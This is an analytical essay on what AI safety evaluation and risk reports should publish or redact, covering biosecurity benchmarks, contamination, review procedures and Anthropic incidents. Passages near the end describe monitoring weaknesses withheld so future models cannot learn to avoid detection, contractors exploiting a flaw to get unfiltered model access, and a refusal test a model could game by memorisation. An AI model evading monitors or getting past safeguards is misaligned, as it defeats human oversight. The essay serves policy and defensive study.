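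Wintermute and colleagues think the systems mostly reacted to wording. The routine tasks contained many alarming terms, while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid the obvious ones. Most refusals came from companies' filters, before the model had examined the data, so the test was particularly hard on filters that look for words. Refusing a routine task isn't always a mistake, because they chose tasks that could have some potential for misuse. They treat the rate of such refusals as a measure of strictness.

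In another test, the agents only judged whether each task was acceptable and did not carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they had to do the work. The improvement is small and based on few runs, because filters blocked so many.

Authors, like the filters, can make the mistake of judging danger by whether a sensitive word appears. A sentence that mentions a pathogen can be harmless, and removing the pathogen's name from a dangerous procedure may leave the procedure intact.

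### A test for one sentence

A writer who is unsure whether a sentence is too operational can check it by asking a few questions. Suppose somebody keeps stealing biscuits from the locked tin in Pellow Joinery's kitchen. The office manager drafts a notice for the wall: "Any desk key opens the tin, and the kitchen is empty from half past twelve to one."

| Question | Answer for the notice |
|---|---|
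| What could a reader do now that they couldn't do before? | Open the tin with nobody watching |
| Would they have found out anyway? | They know when lunch is, but few have tried their desk key |
| Does the sentence join facts that were separate? | Yes, a key and a time make a plan |
| Who is short of this information? | Everyone except the thief |
| How bad is the worst result? | No biscuits |
| Who can fix the problem, and what do they need to know? | Whoever buys the new lock needs to know about the keys |
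| Does the point survive without the detail? | Yes |

The manager could instead write, "The lock on the biscuit tin is faulty, and we are replacing it on Thursday," and tell the person buying the lock about the desk keys privately. People would still learn from this notice that the tin is easy to open until Thursday, so it would be better to put it up on Friday, much as security researchers wait for a patch before they publish a flaw.

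The first notice is merely silly because only biscuits are at stake. If a care home put up the same notice about its medicine cabinet, somebody could die. A writer should therefore answer the question about the worst result first, and be as strict about the others as that answer requires.

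## What should a public report include, and what should it leave out?

A report on an evaluation has dozens of parts, from the number of questions to the prompts that worked best, and someone has to decide who may read each one. Several groups have published rules for these decisions. The rules agree on most parts but conflict over some that a sceptical reader would most like to see.

### Three tiers for biological tests

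The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 proposal for biological tests sorts information into three disclosure tiers and marks the items whose tier may change depending on the result.

| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that may move with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, participants' expertise, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
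| 2: Trusted networks | For example, government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Fully specified threat models, detailed interpretation of results, an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| 3: Private | Those who must guard against the model's risks, such as its developer | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities of the model |

Naming the tested model helps other researchers repeat the work and is usually harmless, but not if the testers have found a way to get dangerous help from that model.

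The Forum's default is to share information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create information or attention hazards. Its proposal is hard to apply to a released model with an unfixed vulnerability. The Forum recommends naming models that are already public, so that outside security experts can help, but it also recommends against naming a model whose vulnerability could significantly increase biological risk.

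If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can fix the vulnerability before naming the model. The Forum also suggests that testers might share a vulnerability more widely after a set time, such as 12 months, which would give a slow developer a reason to fix it sooner. A time limit works badly for open-weight models because the copies people have already downloaded will still be vulnerable when the time is up.

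The tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of the Frontier Model Forum's member companies, which have both commercial and safety reasons to favour caution. The Forum's *Publications* page, which has entries up to July 2026, lists no later version.

Others favor similar arrangements. Navaie proposes a four-level scheme under which researchers can let vetted colleagues repeat a study without publishing its materials. If that is still too risky, they can register the restriction, explain it, and release the materials later. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants supported sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

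Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. This is true of invoice fraud, where the stages are common knowledge, but less true of biology, where Ackerman and colleagues restrict their ordered list of tasks.

### Why "it can't" calls for more openness than "it can"

Some experts want developers to be more open about every part of an evaluation when they claim that a model lacks a capability. The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons: the details are less dangerous if testers have established that the capability is absent, and outsiders need more information to check such a claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

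The need for outside checks is the stronger reason, because a failure to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it unless the testers tried hard. A model might solve none of 20 laboratory problems after one afternoon of testing with a basic prompt, or after three months of testing with search tools and a hundred attempts at each problem. Only the second result would be reassuring, and readers can't tell the two apart without knowing what the testers tried.

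The argument that the details are less dangerous assumes the test was good. If the testers missed an ability, a very detailed report could show an attacker which problems are worth trying again. A later model may also have the ability, and the report will still be online. The extra detail should therefore mostly describe the testers' effort, such as the hours spent, the number of attempts and the tools, while the problems themselves can stay restricted.

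Sometimes a developer makes neither claim, as when Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The public is then relying on the safeguards, so the report should be most open about how thoroughly testers checked them, without explaining how to get past them.

### Canada's default and STREAM's checklist

By contrast, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends as much transparency as possible in its 2026 guidance, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by government bodies that evaluate AI. Evaluators are expected to share more when a system's risk and likely impact are greater. At a minimum, they should explain what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

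The advice to report uncertainty is easy to follow and helps keep readers from making too much of small differences in scores. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better.

The guidance describes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them. It also lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold:

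- datasets with dangerous content
- adversarial methods that would help attackers
- test questions that could end up in a model's training data

Anthropic divided its audiences in a similar way when it reported the network of fake dating apps. It published web domains and app names, which help others recognise the operation. It sent Apple and Google the details specific to their app stores, and told other AI companies how the operators had used their models.

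While the Canadian guidance covers AI evaluations in general, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what a reader needs in order to judge one kind of test, a chemical or biological benchmark. Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance (3):** which attacker and capability the test concerns, what scores would mean, and a sample question.
- **Construction and marking (9):** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, and how far the markers agreed.
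- **Elicitation (3):** the model version, its safeguards, and what testers did to draw out its full ability.
- **Performance (3):** scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines (5):** how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison.
- **Interpretation (5):** the conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, disagreements, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

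Each STREAM criterion earns full, half or no credit. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion that applies. The test itself may still be poor, because STREAM grades only the reporting, but a good report at least lets readers discover that the test is poor.

Most of this information is useless to an attacker. Knowing that the safety team had nine days to read the results, or that two graders disagreed, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Developers can also omit hazardous details without losing credibility if an independent body has seen those details and vouches for them in the report.

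### Where the rules conflict

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | AAIMES Network | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the default? | Hold back until there is high confidence that sharing is safe | Share unless there is a reason to withhold | Share everything on the checklist, with outside confirmation of any hazardous omissions |
| Should the public see a sample question? | Yes, one per benchmark, with hazardous parts removed | For hazardous datasets, describe the data and possibly add synthetic examples | Yes, at least one real question and answer, redacted if necessary |
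| Should the public see how testers drew out the model's ability? | Only in general terms, such as hours spent | Model settings and prompts, but no adversarial techniques | Yes, in detail, though methods of defeating safeguards can go to a third party |

A synthetic sample question is the safest kind to publish, but an evaluator can make it look more demanding than the real test. STREAM's rule is better because the developer has to show a real question and, for full credit, say whether it is typical. McCaslin and colleagues include an example in which notes replace the dangerous steps of an answer and give the number of steps and their approximate length. Readers can then see how demanding the answer was without learning the steps. If redaction would leave nothing useful, a synthetic question could be a fair compromise, provided an outside expert confirms that it resembles the real ones.

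The conflict over elicitation is harder to resolve. According to the Forum, many experts wanted the methods made public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. Part of the problem is that "elicitation" covers both helping a model do its best, by giving it time, tools and repeated attempts, and trying to defeat its safeguards. All three documents allow evaluators to keep ways of defeating safeguards from the public. The time, tools and number of attempts given to the model seem safe to publish and are what readers mainly need.

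Fine-tuning is difficult to report safely, because somebody could use a full account of it to improve an open-weight model in the same way. The Forum keeps the training data private, while STREAM requires a description of the dataset. A report could probably satisfy both by giving the number of training examples and their general subject.

The default matters most for information that no list mentions. The Forum's default of withholding seems right for anything close to a laboratory procedure, because nobody can take back a procedure once it is published. For statistics, staffing and marking, Canada's default of publishing seems right, and the developer should have to explain why a number is dangerous.

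### Questions kept secret to protect the test

Evaluators also withhold harmless questions because published ones may end up in the training data for later models, which can then answer from memory. This is called contamination, and it makes the score a poor guide to how a model would handle new questions.

A canary string is a unique run of characters that evaluators include in published test files. Developers can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on those files. But the string doesn't help if somebody copies the questions without it, or if a developer doesn't search for it.

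A held-out set is a group of questions that evaluators never publish. Suppose an evaluator divides 400 questions at random and publishes half of them. A year later, a new model answers 78% of the public questions correctly but only 61% of the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 26 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model was probably trained on the public half, so the 61% is the score to use.

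The AAIMES Network warns that evaluators have to withhold a large share of their questions, though how large is still under debate. Otherwise, developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

Keeping a test valid requires different rules from protecting the public. Replacing a pathogen's name with a label can make a question less hazardous, but a model might still memorise the answer. The Forum's trusted networks include other AI developers, which may be sensible for sharing hazardous material. But developers should not receive questions meant to stay out of training data, so the AAIMES Network suggests that impartial third parties keep them.

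Evaluators can publish all of a harmless test once they retire it, but they still need to withhold any dangerous procedures in a retired test. A report should therefore give the reason for withholding each group of questions. Otherwise, a developer can make an ordinary quiz sound alarming by calling it too sensitive to release.

Contamination can also bias results in either direction. It can lead to unnecessary safeguards by making a model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. But a model that has learned to refuse the particular requests in a refusal test looks safer than it is. Held-out questions therefore matter more for public safety in refusal tests.

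### Does naming a virus break Anthropic's rule?

Even a rule that sounds clear can be hard to apply. In the biological section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it is withholding the names of institutions, the countries, and "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved". Yet three of the five case studies that follow name a virus or a group of related viruses and describe the research aims in general terms. The other two, on venoms and toxins, are vaguer about what the researchers studied.

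On a plain reading, this breaks the rule, since a virus is a biological agent and its name is fairly specific. But "specific" may refer to finer detail, in which case the report is consistent, because the case studies omit the particular strains, genetic changes and laboratory procedures. Any of these would be more useful to an attacker than the name of a well-known virus.

The rule may also be meant to protect the scientists, who could be in danger if they were identified. A rare strain combined with an unusual technique might identify a laboratory, but the name of a widely studied virus would not. Anthropic also withholds the countries, although it says the scientists worked in places where it offers no service, which narrows the possibilities.

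The finer-detail reading fits the text best, but Anthropic doesn't define its terms, so readers have to guess. Publishing the viruses' names let readers judge whether Anthropic was right to be worried, which they couldn't have done if the report had said only "a virus". It probably added little risk, because these viruses were already well known as dangers, but it did add some, because the report also shows which subjects concerned an AI company's investigators.

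The problem is mainly the wording of the rule. Anthropic could have written, "We name viruses but withhold strains, genetic changes and procedures, because these could help an attacker or identify the scientists." An editor could check every paragraph against that sentence before publication, and readers could do the same afterwards.

### Can secrecy hide a weak test?

The strongest argument for openness is that a developer with a weak test can call it too dangerous to describe. The evidence can't show how often developers do this deliberately, but it shows that they omit a lot of harmless information.

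Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to assess three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully satisfied 8, and at least one partly satisfied another 8. No report satisfied the other 7, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

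Individual tests were reported less fully than this combined total suggests. The best-reported test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

Two of the gaps made the results hard to interpret:

- **Human scores.** Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The comparison is unfair on one test, a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, because the human experts took a harder form of it.
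- **Question format.** OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on that virology test, using questions with one correct choice. SecureBio later tested both on the harder format it recommends, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this was a limitation that readers could easily miss and not a concealed fact.

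Publishing the human scores or the effect of the format would not have helped an attacker. Secrecy better explains the missing sample questions. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or planning. But Reed and colleagues argue that a redacted example would have been possible, and that publishing a single question carries little risk of contamination.

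These three reports were among the most detailed at the time, so they probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. They are also old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Reed and both colleagues had helped to write STREAM, so they may have judged omissions more strictly than others would.

Wider surveys also found gaps in reporting. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025) report that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators and assessed several companies for the first time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models, found systematic gaps in how people report AI evaluations in general. Fear of helping attackers is unlikely to explain most of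 these gaps.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent evidence, assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model assessed, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, relied on public documents and on survey answers from five of the companies, so a company may have run a trial without disclosing it. Outsiders can't tell an undisclosed test from one that never happened, so a report should at least state whether a test took place.

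But even that statement gives little reassurance without any results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an option in which outside evaluators publish only the developer's name and the purpose and dates of their review. This protects the developer's secrets, but readers can't tell from the notice whether the results were excellent or terrible.

### What can be public even when the questions can't

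The best reply to the objection is that evaluators can keep dangerous questions secret and still publish most of what readers need to judge the test. For hazardous datasets, the AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators explain how they created and validated the data and share metadata such as the types of question. The Frontier Model Forum defaults to caution but still wants human scores in the public tier, because they help readers interpret the results and probably don't increase the risk.

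*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much risky biomedical information models reveal under pressure, has a release policy that makes some material public and keeps the rest under restricted access. The public part includes the risk categories, cleaned-up descriptions of all 24 scenarios, the marking scheme, redacted prompt templates, the analysis code and the overall results. Placeholders replace restricted names, quantities and procedures. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics and criticise the marking scheme without seeing a dangerous answer.

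Metadata can't show whether a test is relevant, though, so someone independent has to read the questions. A benchmark might have 500 questions, excellent agreement between markers and a large group of experts for comparison, yet cover only facts that no attacker needs. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, publish a reason for each redaction, and that a confidential panel check whether the material is sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses similar limits on redaction, under which a developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

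### A public summary of an invented evaluation

In an invented example, the developer Brindlow tests its model Linnet 3 and concludes that the model lacks a worrying ability. Because Brindlow is claiming that the model can't do something, its summary describes the testing effort in detail.

| Part | Public text |
|---|---|
| Threat | One or two people without laboratory training try to make a known biological weapon. The test covers one skill they would need, working out why an experiment has failed. |
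| Questions | 150 short-answer questions. Four microbiologists wrote them and two others checked the answers. Brindlow paid all six. |
| Sample | "A student's yeast isn't growing, although the temperature is right. What should she check first?" Accepted answer: whether the yeast is alive. About 80% of the questions are harder. |
| Marking | Two microbiologists marked each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Their kappa was 0.82. |
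| Model | The released version of Linnet 3, with its safeguards off |
| Effort | Staff spent 160 hours improving the prompts. The model had web search and ten minutes per question. |
| Result | 31% correct, averaged over five runs (95% interval 24% to 38%) |
| Human scores | 20 novices averaged 22%, and 12 microbiologists with doctorates averaged 58%. Each answered 30 questions chosen at random, with web search and ten minutes per question. |
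| Conclusion | Linnet 3 probably can't give expert help with failed experiments. Before testing, Brindlow registered a score below 40% as the condition for this conclusion. A higher score would have led to a laboratory trial with novices. |
| Doubts | The test doesn't cover manual skill. One of six internal reviewers thought 40% was too high. The reviewers had 12 days before release. Brindlow expects its next model to score above 40%. |
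| Withheld | 110 questions, to keep them out of training data until Brindlow retires the test; 39 questions and the exact prompts, because they could help an attacker |
| Outside check | The Wexmoor Institute, an invented government body, has read all the withheld material and confirms that this summary describes it accurately. |

A reader could use this summary to dispute Brindlow's conclusion. In one example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below human novices' scores as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Linnet 3 scored nine points above the novices, so by that standard the test doesn't rule the ability out, and the reviewer who thought 40% was too high was probably right. If Brindlow had left out the human scores, readers would have seen only that Linnet 3's score of 31% was safely below the limit.

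## Who decides what is withheld, and who checks them?

Brindlow decided which 39 questions were too dangerous to publish, and the Wexmoor Institute only confirmed the result. Most real developers also make the first decision themselves. Whoever decides usually has a stake in the decision, since a company may want to hide a bad result and a scientist may want to publish a striking one. Outsiders have less at stake, but they need time and permission to read the material.

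### An advisory board changes its answer

Two research groups submitted the disputed H5N1 bird flu papers to *Nature* and *Science* in August 2011. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

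The board could only advise, so the journals still had to decide. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on a government plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them. No such plan existed, and to create one officials would have had to decide who qualified, who would hold the details and how to stop recipients from passing them on.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including many flu specialists and the leaders of both groups. They favoured publishing in full after a delay, partly because limited distribution looked impractical. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. This time it supported full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The Dutch government also required an export licence before one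 group could send its revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June.

The board had new facts in March, so its reversal wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the limited sharing it had chosen in December had also failed, so it had to choose between publishing the papers in full and publishing versions that other scientists could neither check nor use.

Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had designed the March agenda and speaker list to produce the outcome they got. The board deliberated in private, so outsiders couldn't easily judge whether he was right.

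### A signed form for every restriction

Navaie proposes a procedure that would leave a better record. A committee of at least three people would decide on each restriction: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the subject knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer whenever the research claims to reduce a catastrophic risk. For claims that would justify releasing a model, Navaie requires a standing body with recorded minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical research.

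The committee completes and signs a form with five parts. For Brindlow's 39 questions, it might read as follows.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how and at what scale | One or two people without laboratory training could use it to work out why an attempt had failed |
| How plausible this is, and how bad | Few people would try, and the questions alone wouldn't be enough, but a success could kill many people |
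| What could reduce the risk | Redaction would leave almost nothing to read, but vetted researchers could see the questions under an agreement |
| Level of disclosure | Controlled access |
| When to reconsider | In 18 months, or when Brindlow retires the test |

If any part is blank, the committee should refuse the restriction. This puts the burden on whoever wants to withhold something. A public log records the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members, or the restriction's continuation past its review date. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

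The form suits hazards better than other reasons for secrecy. Brindlow also withheld 110 harmless questions to keep them out of training data, and nobody could fill in the form's first line for those questions without inventing an attacker. Naming the signers gives a challenger someone to argue with and the signers a reason to be careful, but it also lets an attacker learn who has read the material.

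Navaie doesn't explain what happens when the members disagree. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to prefer a majority rule, with any dissent recorded in the log. Suppose each of three members independently has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking dangerous material harmless. If all three must sign to withhold the material, they will fail to withhold it 41% of the time, compared with about 7% if two signatures are enough.

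The procedure is only a proposal, and current practice falls far short of it. In a pilot, Navaie looked at whether ten papers on AI alignment cited any independent check of their main claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study. None did. The sample was small and one person did all the coding, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

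### Can a developer strike out a bad result?

A committee of this kind would mainly judge hazards. Outside evaluators also have to stop developers from removing results that are merely embarrassing. SecureBio tests what unreleased AI models can do in biology, and its rules build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, of which it is a member. SecureBio shows the developer its report before publication, and the developer may identify confidential business information for removal, but it cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

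An evaluator can say in one sentence how much was withheld and whether it affects the conclusions. Someone who reads "We removed two passages, and neither affects our conclusions" knows roughly how much to worry about the gaps, provided they trust the evaluator.

SecureBio decides whether material is hazardous by checking it against BioTIER's set of prompts that models should refuse, by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments, or both. A list that existed before the test is faster to use than a committee review and harder to change to suit one awkward result. But SecureBio is applying its own list, and its published rules don't include a review date, named signers or a way to appeal. It could adopt all three from Navaie without slowing down much.

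Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a harder problem. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It never lets payment depend on the results, and it discloses the arrangement in every public report. But it also licenses its tests to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the firms it assesses. Even an evaluator that took no money would need a developer's goodwill to see the next unreleased model. Where it can, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's, which at least makes it harder for the company to quote the results selectively.

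METR has reviewed the text that Anthropic withheld from its own 2025 pilot risk report. Anthropic withheld some of it because of the risk of misuse and some because it was commercially sensitive. It gave all the redacted text to METR and an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR (2025) concluded that the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions "on balance".

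METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That version included five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR also reviewed the section on AI that automates research in a separate Anthropic report from the same month, its general risk report. That section apparently had no specific redactions to assess, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion.

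METR published an original and an updated version of each review. An appendix explains the differences, as METR (2026) notes for the research section, so readers can see what changed during the developer and reviewer's discussions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a short statement that serves the same purpose as SecureBio's. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

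These reviewers can judge a redaction only if the developer wrote the information down and shared it. A developer can also limit a review's scope, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident.

### The redaction that Claude objected to

The Next Web reports that Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. For the review, which took 24 minutes, the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

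Claude first disclosed a conflict of interest: it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that the company could have published an abstracted version.

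Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but the redaction stayed in place. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. thezvi, who thinks well of the report overall, notes that the hidden incident might be worse than the ones Anthropic disclosed.

Claude's objection deserves some weight because it went against the company that trained Claude and commissioned the review. Claude also saw internal discussions that an outside reviewer might never see. Its favourable remarks deserve less weight because Anthropic built Claude, chose it as the reviewer and decided what it could read. A short review by one model also can't show whether a second run would have reached the same view. An outside organisation could settle the redaction question by reading one passage and saying whether an abstracted version would be safe.

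Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully decide whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, can decide that a report meets this definition. In August, Anthropic judged that no model had crossed the research threshold, so its policy didn't require a review. The trust could have requested one anyway, but according to thezvi and The Next Web it had not.

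When a full review does take place, Anthropic's rules for it are fairly strict:

- The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and their superiors, can't have one either, or a close personal relationship with anyone at the company.
- The reviewer's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies.
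- The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
- The public review covers the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them and whether they strike a reasonable balance. It also covers whether any hidden passage bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

The last requirement is the most valuable because a reviewer who can't reveal a hidden passage can still warn readers that the disagreement depends on it. The weak point is that the people who approved the redactions help decide whether they are serious enough for an outsider to check. Anthropic does share the unredacted report with at least 200 people who can object. This is a real safeguard, although they all work for the company.

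The August report also withholds some information to keep it from future AI models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains that some weaknesses in the company's monitoring appear only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A model that learned about them might use them to avoid detection. This reason is plausible, but it could justify withholding almost any embarrassing fact about monitoring, so an outside reviewer would be especially useful here.

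### What the law lets developers remove

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents, and it sets rules for what they may redact. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has different redaction rules. This section also covers Anthropic's policy for comparison.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's policy |
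|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer may remove | What it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey the law | Anything that would undermine safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | Material withheld for legal reasons, intellectual property, public safety or privacy, though the list isn't exhaustive |
| What readers learn about the gaps | The character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | No separate explanation of each removal, since the public version is a summary | That each redaction exists, usually with a brief reason |
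| What happens to the full text | The developer keeps the unredacted information for five years | The EU's AI Office receives the full framework and model reports, unless national security law prevents it, and the developer keeps supporting records for at least ten years | At least 200 employees see it, as do outside reviewers when there is a full review |

Under California's law, the public can see that something is missing and roughly why, but developers don't routinely have to send the missing text to anyone who could check the reason. In Europe, officials can read the full report, but the public gets a summary and may not know where the cuts are. A law that combined the two approaches would be stronger than either and would add little work for developers, who already have to write the full version.

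A required explanation can still contain almost no information. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell from the title what the appendix is about. Sometimes even the subject is sensitive, but when it isn't, a title such as "Details of classifier testing" would do no harm and would help outsiders know which specialist to ask for.

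### Fifty thousand people without the filter

Withholding details from a report may not keep them from someone who can question the model itself. Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test models. The Next Web, citing the August document, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

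The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the records that would normally have reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors couldn't have screened out even the attackers described in Anthropic's lower biological threshold, who have only basic training. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, though their access could have been limited to rating a fixed set of answers.

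The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
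| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person would have been hardest to spot in those transcripts, because dangerous questions look normal in red-teaming. If the 30 were a random sample of the 378 and none were bad, there could still be as many as about 35 bad ones in the whole group, at 95% confidence. Staff could have read the other 348 in a few days. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to detect harmful content, and the published account doesn't give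 the model's error rate.

Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind had become more likely. It has raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible", in its February report, to "low", because that report had not covered the contractor platforms at all. A review of redactions could not have caught the mistake, because Anthropic didn't know about the gap and so had not hidden it from the reviewers.

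In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the blocking filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Most of the standard precautions for sharing sensitive systems are long-established and routine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several that other industries use with outside auditors: personnel screening, temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, and a record of who did what. The contractor platforms fell short on screening, access limits and records. Outside safety evaluators, however, often get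 too little access. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

It is odd for a company to guard its secrets closely from a few known evaluators while thousands of unvetted contractors use its models without a key filter. Charnock and colleagues take the risks of wider access seriously, since an evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, misuse an unfiltered model or carry ideas to a competitor. They think technical and legal controls can probably handle these risks, though the controls need staff time that a company may not have. The contractor case supports both points, because the missing controls were ordinary ones and nobody noticed their absence for eleven months.

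### How long should a review take?

The bird flu papers took nine or ten months from submission to publication, and the dispute took up much of that time. AI developers release models much faster. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days and schedules a new risk report every three to six months. METR's review of the research section came out on 8 May, more than two months after the policy that introduced these reports took effect. If reports appeared every three months and each review took two months, readers would have a current review only a third of the time.

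Charnock and colleagues expect that giving evaluators more time will make tests more accurate, since they can repeat tests and fix mistakes. But longer reviews take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. A month's delay is worth accepting if the alternative is to release a model that helps people make weapons. Delaying a report on a model that is already public is harder to justify, because people are exposed to the risk while they wait to read about it.

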